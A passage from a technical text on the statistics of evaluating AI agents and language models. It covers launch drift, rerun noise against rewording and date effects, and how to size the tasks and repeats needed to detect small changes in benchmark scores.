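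Whether a result counts as equivalent also depends on the margin. Nguyen tested whether removing a coding agent's earlier reasoning from its prompts affected how many of 231 tasks it solved. The change was −2.1 points, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to +0.4. This would count as equivalent with a margin of 5 points, but not with 3.45 points, the smallest gain that Nguyen elsewhere requires before adopting a new version of the agent. Nguyen reports a failure to detect a change and does not claim equivalence, which is right because the experiment was not designed to show it.

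### Drift between launches

Sheng and colleagues launched the same 324 hammer pairs eleven times with identical code. The baseline success rate varied over a range of 14.5 points, more than the 13.5-point effect of the repair. They calculate that chance alone would produce a range of about 9 points, or somewhat more because the pairs came from only 108 scenes. But every launch used the same scenes, so scene difficulty cannot add to the range, and run noise alone should produce about 8 points. The observed range was much wider, so something else differed between launches, but the team found no trend over time and no cause.

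If they had run the baseline in one launch and the repair in another, drift could have created an effect of this size or hidden a real one. The cluster bootstrap would not have detected this, because it measures how much the result depends on the choice of scenes, and a bad launch affects all scenes at once. More repeats within the same two launches would not have helped either.

Comparing each condition with a baseline from its own launch cancels any drift that the two share. It also makes the comparison of two repairs less precise, because that comparison then involves run noise from four sets of runs instead of two. The learned repair and the script failed to pass this more cautious comparison.

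Interleaving all the arms in a single launch is better. In the experiment on prompts, Nguyen ran five arms back to back on each task and varied their order, for 4,620 runs in all. Another program took up GPU memory for most of that time, and the experiment stopped three times, once because the computer ran out of memory. If Nguyen had finished each arm before starting the next, these problems could have affected one arm much more than the rest. Varying the order matters too, because the first run of a task might change the state of the machine for the second, and with a fixed order this would always affect the same arms.

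Some systems drift less than this. Nguyen ran an unchanged coding agent in two separate sessions, four times on each of 128 tasks. It solved 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 in the second, a difference of 1.17 points. Run noise alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.4 points. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved ten, so all the noise came from the other 35. The results show no sign of drift, though two sessions are too few to rule out occasional drift.

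The robot experiment also shows how well pairing within a launch can work. In the second round, Sheng and colleagues repeated three of their earlier hammer conditions on all 972 pairs. Each condition's gain over its own baseline was within 1.5 points of the earlier result.

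## Tool calls at temperature zero: putting rerun noise and prompt effects on one scale

An unchanged rerun of the robot's hammer job flipped the outcome 40% of the time. When a language model answers one request at temperature zero, the outcome hardly ever flips, so rerunning it reveals very little. Rewording the request without changing its meaning may still flip the outcome, and an evaluator needs to know whether rewording or rerunning has the larger effect. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* and reported that rewording produced 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. Most of that gap comes from comparing standard deviations in different units.

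### 150 requests, ten reruns and four rewordings

The tasks come from *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a benchmark that gives a model a plain-language request and a description of the available functions, and requires it to write the correct function call. A program checks the function's name and arguments against the accepted answers without executing the call. Chen and colleagues used 150 tasks from two categories. In the "multiple" category, the model picks one function from several, and in the "parallel" category it makes several independent calls. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes both categories in detail.

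The team ran three hosted models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.5 Flash) ten times each on 150 tasks, without changing anything between runs. The outcome changed at least once on one task for the 8B model (0.7%), three tasks for the 70B model (2.0%) and four tasks for Gemini (2.7%).

They then changed the prompt in four ways and ran each version five times. One version collapsed the spaces and line breaks in the request, and another put neutral labels around it. The other two added a generic instruction, either to use the tools when needed or to answer with a function call instead of prose. Calling these two instructions harmless is an assumption, because malformed calls made up 30% of the 8B model's failures in the baseline runs, and a reminder to use the function-calling format might prevent some of them.

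Accuracy barely changed across the four versions. It was 71% to 73% for the 8B model, 82% for the 70B model and 80% to 82% for Gemini. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at changes on individual tasks, and the large ratios come from those changes.

### Two standard deviations in different units

The rerun figure is a standard deviation of differences between whole-benchmark scores. For example, two runs of the 8B model might score 107/150 and 108/150, a difference of 0.67 points. Over all pairs of runs, these differences had a standard deviation of 0.28 points.

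The prompt figure is a standard deviation of differences on single tasks, each of which is −100, 0 or +100 points. For the 8B model, the median standard deviation over the six possible pairs of prompt versions was 16 points. Dividing 16 by 0.28 gives the reported ratio of 58.

A score averages 150 tasks, so it varies much less than a single outcome. Wang shows that if chance affects each task independently, then

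$$\text{SD of score difference} = \frac{\text{SD of single-task difference}}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

With $N = 150$, the two differ by a factor of about 12 even when the underlying noise is identical.

To compare like with like, the rerun figure can be converted to single tasks. If a model passes a share $a$ of the tasks, its outcomes (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) have variance $a(1-a)$. If the outcomes of two runs have correlation $r$ across tasks, the variance of their difference is $2a(1-a) - 2ra(1-a)$, so

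$$\text{SD of single-task difference} = \sqrt{2a(1-a)(1-r)}.$$

The paper gives $r = 0.997$ for the 8B model, whose accuracy was about 0.71. The result is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.71 \times 0.29 \times 0.003} \approx 0.035$, or 3.5 points. The same calculation gives about 10 points for the 70B model ($r = 0.966$) and 11 for Gemini ($r = 0.961$).

The paper's other numbers confirm this reading. The 8B model's ten scores had a standard deviation of 0.00210819, which equals $\sqrt{0.1}/150$, the value that results if one task has a different outcome in one run. Ten runs form 45 pairs, nine of which include that run, so there were nine flips among 45 × 150 = 6,750 pairs of outcomes. The square root of 9/6,750 is 3.7 points, close to the 3.5 from the rounded correlation. An appendix table lists rerun standard deviations for single tasks, and those for the 8B model also correspond to nine flips, five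 in one group of pairs and four in the other. According to the table's caption, these figures are not comparable with the score-level ones.

The prompt figures also convert back into flips. Each comparison covers 750 pairs of outcomes, from 150 tasks with five runs each. The smallest standard deviation, 0.0516742, equals $\sqrt{2/749}$, which is the value produced by two flips in opposite directions. All 18 comparisons in the table convert to whole numbers of flips, so these figures must describe single tasks.

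| Model | Rerun SD, score | Rerun SD, single task | Median prompt SD, single task | Reported ratio | Recalculated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 3.7 | 16 | 58 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.1 | 11 | 19 | 16 | 1.7 |

The standard deviations are in percentage points. The last column was calculated from the paper's tables and does not appear in the paper. For the 70B model, rewording the prompt changed outcomes no more than rerunning it did.

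Even the ratio of 4.5 is fragile, because it depends on one odd run. If that run had matched the other nine, the rerun standard deviation would have been zero and the ratio infinite. Chen and colleagues give a bootstrap interval of 0 to 0.85 points for the 8B model's score-level figure. Because the interval includes zero, the data put no upper limit on the ratio. They also checked whether reruns differed more when the provider had changed its server configuration, and concluded that these changes were not the main cause of the noise. For the 8B model, all nine flips in that check involve the same odd run, which is too little evidence for a conclusion.

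### What remains of the prompt effect

Flip rates are easier to interpret than these standard deviations. The median share of outcomes that flipped between two prompt versions was 2.7% for the 8B model, 1.0% for the 70B model and 3.5% for Gemini. The rerun rates were 0.13%, 1.0% and 1.2%, respectively.

The comparisons between prompt versions also contain rerun noise, because each compares a run with one wording to a run with another. Subtracting the rerun rate leaves about 2.5% for the 8B model, nothing for the 70B model and 2.2% for Gemini. As in the robot experiment, this remainder estimates the mean squared change in success probability, assuming the reworded prompts are as noisy as the original. If rewording changed a task's outcome either completely or not at all, it changed about four of the 150 tasks for the 8B model and three for Gemini.

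The paper is therefore still right that accuracy can stay the same while different tasks pass, though the effect is smaller. Switching the 8B model from the version with the tool instruction to the one with labels turned 15 passes into failures and 10 failures into passes, so accuracy fell by only 0.7 points even though 25 outcomes flipped. Someone studying which requests the model gets wrong would see a slightly different set with each version.

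The largest change in Gemini's accuracy was a drop of two points, with 24 outcomes changing from correct to incorrect and nine from incorrect to correct. A McNemar test on these 33 flips gives p = 0.014, but it treats five nearly identical runs of each task as independent. If each affected task flipped in all five runs, only about five tasks would have worsened and two improved, and p would be 0.45.

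Rerun noise and prompt effects can also be compared on the score scale, which matters more to someone reading a leaderboard. The 8B model's four accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, compared with 0.2 for single baseline runs. The figures are 0.9 and 0.8 for Gemini, and 0.1 and 0.7 for the 70B model. Each of the four accuracies averages five runs, which removes some rerun noise, and four values give only a rough estimate. Even so, the ratios of about 4, 1 and 0.1 are far below 58, 16 and 11.

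Chen and colleagues advise evaluators to do fewer reruns and instead add prompt variations, grader checks or tasks. Adding prompt variations is reasonable for the 8B model, but the 70B results don't support it. Adding tasks would probably help most. With 150 tasks and 80% accuracy, task sampling alone gives a model's score a standard error of 3.3 points, far more than either reruns or prompt wording contributed here.

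Prompt effects can exceed rerun noise when both are measured on the same scale. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) to measure both for a language model that grades research questions at temperature zero. For one of its two labels, kappa was 0.95 and 0.91 on plain reruns and 0.68 after a rewording with the same meaning. Rerun noise at temperature zero is not always tiny, however. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two other graders flipped 2.8% and 7.9% of their verdicts.

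A design without reruns cannot separate rerun noise from prompt effects. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) divided the variation in a model's outcomes into differences between questions and differences between wordings of the same question. They found that wording could account for up to half of the variation, but they ran each wording only once, so they describe this share as an upper bound. In the 70B tool-calling results, rerun noise alone could account for a share that large.

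### When the baseline reproduces exactly

An evaluator who runs a model on local hardware can sometimes remove rerun noise completely. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) did this in *The Date You Didn't Set* to study changes to the date in the system prompt, which often happen without anyone choosing them. Many models come with a chat template, code that formats a request before the model reads it. Some templates insert today's date into the system prompt, so the same evaluation sends a different prompt each day.

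The team tested six open models on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, grade-school mathematics, instruction following and programming, for 24 combinations of model and benchmark with 96 test tasks each. Each model always chose its most probable token, and the hardware, software and batch size stayed fixed. Regenerating the baseline produced byte-for-byte identical text in all 24 combinations.

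The rerun control therefore produces no flips, however many times the evaluator repeats it. Any flip after a change of date must come from that change, though not necessarily from the date's meaning, since even a stray space can change the outcome when two options are nearly tied.

Zahran and colleagues ran every task with the baseline date and eight random dates from 2024 to 2026. Between two of these nine dates, a median of 6.6% of tasks flipped, and the maximum for any combination was 23.7%. Accuracy changed by a median of only 2.3 points, because most flips cancelled out. In one programming comparison, an average of 20.5% of SmolLM3's tasks flipped, while its score changed by 3.5 points.

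The tasks do not depend on the date. One task was to find the zeros of $x^2+1$ in arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 counts as 0. With the date set to 10 February 2025, Llama 3.2 3B wrote that $1^2+1 = 2$ is not zero and answered wrongly. With the date set to 12 February, it wrote that the sum is zero and answered correctly.

Comparing each random date with the baseline gives 192 exact McNemar tests. Two had p below 0.05, one of them for a gain in accuracy, and neither was significant after a Bonferroni correction. With 96 tasks and a flip rate of 6.6%, a typical comparison has about six flips, and the test rejects only if all six are in the same direction, so a loss of a few points of accuracy could easily go undetected.

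As with the agent that never varies, these p-values matter only for claims about new tasks of the same kind.

The tests easily detected severe damage. Zahran and colleagues searched all years for the dates that most changed a model's output, then tested those dates on tasks that the search had not used. For Llama 3.1 8B, the date 17 January 3846 broke 36 of the 96 general-knowledge tasks and rescued one (p = 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰). The model refused most of the broken tasks, sometimes questioning the date. Across two ways of selecting dates, five comparisons, all for the two Llama models, remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 48 tests. No realistic date caused a significant loss.

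An evaluator who runs the baseline on Monday and the perturbed arm on Tuesday may therefore be testing two changes at once. Zahran and colleagues audited eleven evaluation programs, and none fixed the date by default. Fixing the same date in both arms removes the problem but, like using a single seed, ties the result to one arbitrary setting.

### Harmless changes as the control

Rerunning a deterministic model gives the same output every time, so the control has to be a change that should not matter, such as moving the date in the prompt by one day. Zahran and colleagues compared three pairs of consecutive dates, whose prompts differed by exactly one token, and a median of 4.3% of tasks flipped. Changing the batch size from 32 to 8 with the date fixed flipped 4.2%.

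This table shows the average share of tasks that flipped for each model. The last column covers the change under study, and the other two can serve as controls.

| Model | One day apart | Batch size | Two dates from 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.2% | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6% | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 16.0% | 16.4% | 15.9% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 6.1% | 4.9% | 5.9% |
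| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 8.9% | 8.6% | 9.5% |

For four of the six models, changing the date by months or years flipped about as many tasks as changing it by one day. Almost any disturbance has the same effect on SmolLM3, so its 15.9% is not evidence of strong sensitivity to the date. For the two Llama models, however, larger date changes flipped more tasks on all four benchmarks, and the month had the most influence on their output. If the only control had been an empty rerun, we would have attributed every flip in the last column to the meaning of the date.

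The same approach works for other perturbations. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they reworded one sentence instead, it changed 14.1% of its answers. The similar rates give little reason to think the model is especially sensitive to gender.

They also tested two Llama models on medical triage questions, this time with random sampling. Of 24 combinations of perturbation, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated sampling of the original prompt would produce. Twelve of those 14 no longer showed excess change when compared with a paraphrase instead. Even when sampling is random, a rerun control does not account for sensitivity to wording.

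The control has to be about as large as the perturbation. Yang and colleagues had a model paraphrase 5% to 60% of the tokens in each prompt, and the flip rate on one triage question rose from 6% to 14% as that share grew. Using a fully rewritten prompt as the control would make a one-word swap look harmless. A long added warning would look too powerful compared with a one-token change of date, so a better control is a neutral passage of the same length in the same place.

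To test whether a perturbation flips more tasks than its control, an evaluator can run McNemar's test on the flips. The test compares the number of tasks that flipped only under the perturbation with the number that flipped only under the control. The result generalizes to new tasks, but only for the control chosen, because a different control paraphrase might have flipped twice as many tasks.

Using several harmless variants solves that problem. If the perturbation were no different from them, it would be equally likely to hold any rank when all are ordered by number of flips. With eight variants, it would cause the most flips one time in nine, so even ranking first gives p = 0.11. Reaching 0.05 requires 19 variants, which takes little compute for single tool calls but a lot for long agent runs.

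Running both arms under several harmless variants is often more useful. A task's success probability is then the share of variants on which the agent passes, and variation between variants replaces run noise. Wang likewise counts prompt formatting among the sources of noise in a model's answers. The formula for the mean squared effect from the robot experiment still applies, but the disagreement between arms should be computed from runs with different variants, because sharing a date or wording may push two runs toward the same outcome. For the net effect, using the same variants in both arms is an advantage, since it can cancel some of the noise.

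Paraphrases can fail as controls if they change the meaning. In a medical case, a small rewording may make a symptom sound less certain, and the model's response should then change. Yang and colleagues point out that this inflates the effect measured for the control and makes real effects harder to detect. Using dates as the control avoids the problem on tasks unrelated to time, but an agent that books flights or searches for recent news needs a different control.

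## 60,000 coding-agent runs: how many tasks and how many repeats

The tool-calling models in the noise-floor audit answered each request in one step, and their outcomes rarely changed on a rerun. Coding agents take dozens of steps per task and vary much more, so an evaluator has to decide how many tasks to use and how many times to repeat each one. Bjarnason and colleagues, whose two diverging Django runs appeared earlier, collected enough data to work out both numbers.

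The study paired each of three open-weight models with each of two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its steps. Each pair ran at its usual temperature and at temperature zero, which makes 12 configurations. Each configuration attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 runs. The tasks are real issues from open-source Python projects, and software tests check whether the agent fixed them.

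A sweep is one run of each of the 500 tasks. The table gives the average success rate over ten sweeps, with the standard deviation between sweeps, in percentage points, in brackets.

| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
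| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The gap between a configuration's best and worst of ten sweeps ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. This gap grows with the number of sweeps, since ten draws from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations and two draws only about one. The standard deviation is therefore a better number to apply to other experiments. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two sweeps of an unchanged agent differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time.

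Temperature zero did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six rows. It was higher in four and the same in the other two. This is weak evidence that temperature zero adds noise, because ten sweeps estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, and the pooled difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.17). But it gives an evaluator no reason to expect that temperature zero will require fewer repeats. Lowering the temperature also changed the agent being tested. DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower with one scaffold and 15 points lower with the other.

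Temperature zero helps so little because runs still separate early. With DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 at the usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero. Both are within the first 1% of the run, so nearly all of the agent's decisions come after the split.

### Repeats on the same 500 tasks

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. By convention, evaluators aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The test detects an effect when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all estimates fall below that threshold, so the power is 50%. For 80% power, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean.

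Let $s$ be the standard deviation between sweeps and $d$ the effect the evaluator wants to detect. The difference between two averages of $n$ sweeps has standard error $s\sqrt{2/n}$. Setting $d$ to 2.80 times this and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2 s^2}{d^2}.$$

Bjarnason and colleagues used this formula to calculate the number of sweeps needed in each arm, for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they observed:

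| Effect to detect | s = 0.7 | s = 1.5 | s = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of sweeps needed to detect it. Detecting a gain of 1 point at the median noise level takes 36 sweeps per arm, or 36,000 agent runs across both arms.

The small entries are optimistic because the formula treats $s$ as known. A t-test on two sweeps per arm would have to estimate it with only two degrees of freedom, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 4.30. The remedy, which Wang also recommends, is to estimate the noise from individual tasks. Two sweeps give 500 pairs of outcomes, and the share of pairs that disagree measures run noise far better than the difference between the two totals.

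Noise can also be much higher when the experiment repeats a whole development process. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines methods that automatically rewrite an agent's scaffold, so each repeat starts from scratch and produces a different agent. The median margin reported in nine papers on such methods was 3.4 points. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench, detecting that margin takes 23 independent repeats per method, and detecting 1.2 points takes 181. Under the formula, these counts imply a standard deviation of about 4 points between repeats.

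These calculations all treat the tasks as fixed, so the 36 sweeps show whether a change gains a point on these 500 issues but don't show whether it would do the same on a new set of issues.

### Variance for new tasks

For a claim about new tasks, the calculation needs the mean within-task variance, $v$, and the variance of the perturbation's effect across tasks, $t^2$. Here $v$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over tasks, where $p$ is a task's success probability.

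Suppose the agent runs each of $N$ tasks $m$ times in each arm, and both arms are equally noisy. The run noise of one pair is then $2v$, and the formula from the robot experiment becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{net effect}) = \frac{t^2 + 2v/m}{N}.$$

Miller gives a version in which the two arms can have different noise levels and numbers of runs. For a fixed set of tasks, the $t^2$ term drops out.

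We can estimate $v$ from the SWE-bench data. A sweep's score is the average of 500 outcomes, so its variance is $s^2 = v/500$, and a standard deviation of 1.5 points gives $v = 500 \times 0.015^2 \approx 0.11$. A plain rerun would then flip the outcomes of $2v$, or about 22%, of the tasks.

The paper's other results provide a check on $v$. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, at least one of five attempts succeeds on 52.9% of tasks on average, and all five succeed on 15.5%. If $q = p(1-p)$, the gap between these two probabilities on a single task is $5q(1-q)$, so the observed gap of 37.4 points means that $q(1-q)$ averages 0.075. Since $q$ is never above 1/4, $v$ lies between 0.075 and 0.10. This configuration's standard deviation gives a slightly higher value, 0.11, but the difference is well within the error of a standard deviation based on ten sweeps. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent, the same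 argument gives 0.054 to 0.072, and the standard deviation gives 0.06.

$t^2$ depends on the perturbation, so it can't be estimated from this study. The value of 0.01 used below is an assumption. It corresponds to a change that raises or lowers each task's success probability by about 10 percentage points, or one that completely reverses the outcome of one task in a hundred and doesn't affect the others. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, Wang found that the standard error from task sampling on SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of the standard error from run noise. With $v = 0.11$, that ratio gives a $t^2$ of about 0.006.

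With 500 tasks, the formula gives the following standard errors. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting, and it equals 2.80 standard errors. All figures are in percentage points.

| Runs per task in each arm | Standard error, new tasks | Minimum detectable effect, new tasks | Minimum detectable effect, same 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
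| 5 | 1.05 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 36 | 0.57 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| No limit | 0.45 | 1.3 | 0 |

With one run per arm, the experiment has nearly the same power to detect a gain on these 500 tasks as an average gain on tasks of this kind, because most of the noise comes from variation between runs. The gap in power grows with more repeats. With 36 runs per arm, the power to detect a 1-point gain is 80% for these 500 tasks, but only about 42% for the average over tasks of this kind. No number of repeats would raise the second figure above 61%.

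According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench leaderboard requires at least five runs per task. Five runs remove most of the avoidable noise if the benchmark is large, but on 100 tasks with the same $v$ and $t^2$, the minimum detectable effect would still be 6.6 points.

### When to buy tasks and when to buy runs

If an evaluator can make 2,500 runs per arm and has plenty of tasks, running 2,500 tasks once gives a standard error of 0.97 points for new tasks. Running 500 tasks five times gives 1.05, and running 100 tasks 25 times gives 1.38. Spreading a fixed number of runs over more tasks is never worse, because only adding tasks reduces task sampling error.

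*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) is at the far end of this range. It ran each configuration 52 times on a single task and measured the quality of the resulting program on a continuous scale. This design shows in detail how an agent's results vary on one task, but it can't estimate an average over tasks. With one task and a $t^2$ of 0.01, the standard error for new tasks would be at least 10 points.

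Repeats make sense when tasks are scarce or expensive. Someone has to find a suitable issue, build its environment and check that the tests grade it correctly. If preparing one more task costs as much as $c$ agent runs, the total cost is $N(c + 2m)$. Minimizing the variance for a given total cost gives

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{v\,c}{t^2}}.$$

With $v = 0.11$ and $t^2 = 0.01$, the best number of runs per arm is about 3 if a task costs as much as one run, and about 11 if it costs as much as ten runs. If the tasks already exist and $c$ is close to zero, the evaluator should run each task once before repeating any.

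A large $t^2$ favors more tasks over more repeats. In an example from Miller comparing two models, $t^2$ is 1/9 and each model has a within-task variance of 1/6. With 198 questions, going from one to ten answers per question lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Most of that gain comes from the first few repeats, because three answers per question already reduce the run noise to the level of the task-to-task variation.

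Comparing an agent with a version that differs in one detail is usually more like comparing Wang's two training runs than Miller's two models, so adding repeats stays useful for longer. The difference between Wang's training runs had a $z$ of 1.7 with one answer per question. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised $z$ to 3.5 without any new questions.

When the conclusions only need to cover the tasks tested, the total number of runs determines the precision, so 500 tasks run ten times each give the same precision as 1,000 similarly noisy tasks run five times each.

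### Planning with one run per arm

With a single run per arm, the evaluator doesn't need separate values for $v$ and $t^2$. Their combined effect appears in the flip rate, which equals $2v + t^2 + d^2$ on average if the runs are independent. The number of tasks required is therefore

$$N = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\frac{\text{flip rate} - d^2}{d^2},$$

where $z_\alpha = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$ for the usual targets.

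For example, an evaluator who expects 17% of tasks to flip and wants to detect a 5-point loss needs $7.84 \times (0.17 - 0.0025)/0.0025$, or 526 tasks. Detecting a 3-point loss takes 1,474. A coding agent as noisy as the median configuration on SWE-bench Verified has a flip rate of about 23.5%, so detecting a 2-point change would take about 4,600 tasks. With only 500 tasks, 15 runs per arm would give the same power for new tasks, but this would take 7,500 runs per arm instead of 4,600. Bjarnason and colleagues' table gives nine runs per arm because it covers only the fixed tasks.

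A common mistake halves the answer. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, considers two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.30. The variance of the paired difference is

$$0.65 \times 0.35 + 0.60 \times 0.40 - 2 \times 0.30 \times \sqrt{0.2275 \times 0.24} = 0.327,$$

which leads to 1,028 tasks. The shortcut starts with a calculator for unpaired proportions, gets 736, and multiplies by one minus the correlation to account for pairing. The result is 515. The correction for pairing is right, but 736 includes the variance of only one arm, and the difference between two arms contains the noise of both.

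Kotawala lists Cohen's textbook, G*Power and R's *pwr* package as sources of the figure of 736. That is doubtful for *pwr*, because its two-sample function accounts for the noise in both arms and should return about 1,471. Its one-sample function does give 736. Working from the flip rate avoids the problem because the flip rate already includes the noise from both arms.

An experiment needs more tasks when the tasks are related. If they come in groups of average size $k$ and the differences within a group have correlation $r$, the number of tasks must grow by a factor of about $1 + (k-1)r$. In Kotawala's data from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one pair of models differed by 6.6 points, which 433 independent questions would have been enough to detect. But the gap came mainly from certain subjects. A correlation of only 0.036 within subjects of about 859 questions multiplied the number needed by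 31.5, to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 repositories, so a change that mainly helps with one of them could cause the same problem.

### Why power at the observed effect adds nothing

Kotawala also applied the sample-size formula to 40 finished comparisons among five open-weight models on four benchmarks from a public leaderboard. For each, Kotawala calculated how many questions would be needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, and called the comparison unresolved if the benchmark had fewer. Eleven of the 40 were unresolved, including all seven with gaps of 2 points or less. All comparisons with gaps above 5 points were resolved.

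A gap is "unresolved" when the benchmark has too few questions for a gap of that size. This happens exactly when the observed gap is less than 2.80 standard errors, or equivalently when the two-sided p-value is above about 0.005, so a gap can be statistically significant and still unresolved. In a separate set of comparisons on MMLU-Pro, one gap had a p-value of 0.008 but was unresolved because it would have taken 13,086 questions to resolve and the benchmark has 12,032. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single comparison the measure adds no information beyond the p-value.

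The same is true of power calculated from an observed effect. If $z$ is the observed effect divided by its standard error, the calculated power is approximately

$$\Phi(|z| - 1.96),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Since $z$ also determines the p-value, each p-value corresponds to one value of this "observed power". A p-value of 0.05 always gives 50%, and a larger one always gives less. The running example, with 12 broken and 5 rescued pairs, has $z = 1.70$ and an observed power of 40%.

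Power calculated from the observed effect only restates the p-value, although evaluators sometimes cite low power after a nonsignificant result as a separate reason to suspect a real effect. Power is informative when the effect size comes from outside the data. For example, if the smallest loss worth acting on is 5 points, an evaluator can say that an experiment with 100 tasks and a 17% flip rate had about a 23% chance of detecting a loss that large. After the experiment, the confidence interval is more useful than power because it shows which effects the data exclude.

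### Pilots

The formulas require a noise level, and taking one from another study is risky. Jarmak warns that the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points is not a universal constant and advises measuring the spread in your own setup first. Even within Bjarnason and colleagues' data, $v$ ranges from about 0.02 to 0.16. Nguyen's small coding agent, which never solved 83 of its 128 tasks, had a $v$ of about 0.05. Assuming that every run had the same 19.5% chance of success would have given 0.16, about three times the actual value.

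In a simple pilot, the evaluator runs the baseline twice on a random sample of the tasks. Half the share of tasks whose outcome flips between runs is an unbiased estimate of $v$. With 50 tasks and a true flip rate of 22%, the estimated flip rate will usually lie between 11% and 34%. The required number of tasks is nearly proportional to the flip rate, so a plan based on 11% would include only about half the tasks needed. Planning for a value toward the upper end is safer.

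Estimating $t^2$ takes repeats in both arms and many more tasks, because it is a small difference between two noisy disagreement rates. It usually makes more sense to try several plausible values of $t^2$ and see whether the design changes.

The experiment should be planned around the smallest effect that would change the decision, not the effect estimated in a pilot. In a pilot with 50 tasks and one run per arm, the standard error of the net effect would be about 7 points, so a true 2-point loss could easily look like a 9-point loss or a 5-point gain. An experiment planned around the 9-point loss would be far too small to detect the real one.

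### Sparse designs

With few tasks, the large-sample formulas overstate the power of exact tests. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) compared 34 agent configurations on 48 SWE-bench tasks. The most accurate configuration cost $170.78 to run and solved seven more tasks than one that cost $34.16. This difference of 14.6 percentage points was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

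The exact McNemar test requires at least six flips for significance, so with 48 tasks, an observed net effect below 6/48, or 12.5 points, cannot be significant. The minimum detectable effect is well above 12.5 points, because if a perturbation truly broke 12.5% of tasks and rescued none, six or more of the 48 would break only 57% of the time.

Suppose instead that it breaks 25% of tasks and rescues 5%, for a net loss of 20 points. The large-sample calculation gives 78% power with 48 tasks. The power is actually 68% for the exact test and 75% for mid-p when we add up the probabilities of every possible number of flips and every split between breaks and rescues. The large-sample calculation is more accurate with hundreds of tasks. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 tasks and a target power of 80%, the median power was 76% for the exact test and 79% for mid-p.

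Summing over every possible outcome becomes impractical when the plan includes repeated runs, related tasks or Holm's correction, but simulation still works. The evaluator assigns each simulated task a baseline success probability and an effect, draws passes and fails for all the planned runs, and applies the planned analysis. After several thousand repetitions, the share that reject the null hypothesis estimates the power. Running the same simulation with every effect set to zero estimates the false alarm rate, a useful check on the analysis.

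The simulation should draw each task's success probability from a smooth distribution with the right mean and the corrected $v$, rather than use the raw pass fractions from a pilot. With raw fractions, a task that failed all three pilot runs would be given a probability of zero and fail every simulated run, although it may well pass one time in five. Raw fractions from three runs also understate $v$ by a third on average.

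Ready-made tools can help, but their assumptions need checking. The power formula in the Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) assumes unpaired samples, so it overestimates the number of tasks needed when the arms share tasks. The library's simulation option lets the user set the fraction of items whose outcomes are linked by shared difficulty. Chandrahas describes the simulation as simplified and its results as indicative.

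### Stopping early

Checking results as they arrive and stopping once they are significant raises the false alarm rate of an ordinary test, because each look is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. With five evenly spaced looks at the 5% level, the rate is about 14%. Lowering the threshold at each look to p = 0.016 brings it back to 5%, so experimenters can still stop early to save money on expensive agent runs.

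Checking the data after every result is much worse. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) simulated 2,000 leaderboard entries from the results of poker-playing agents, adjusted so that the true effect was zero. Stopping at the first favorable check produced a false claim for 61% of the entries, and half of those claims came within 59 hands.

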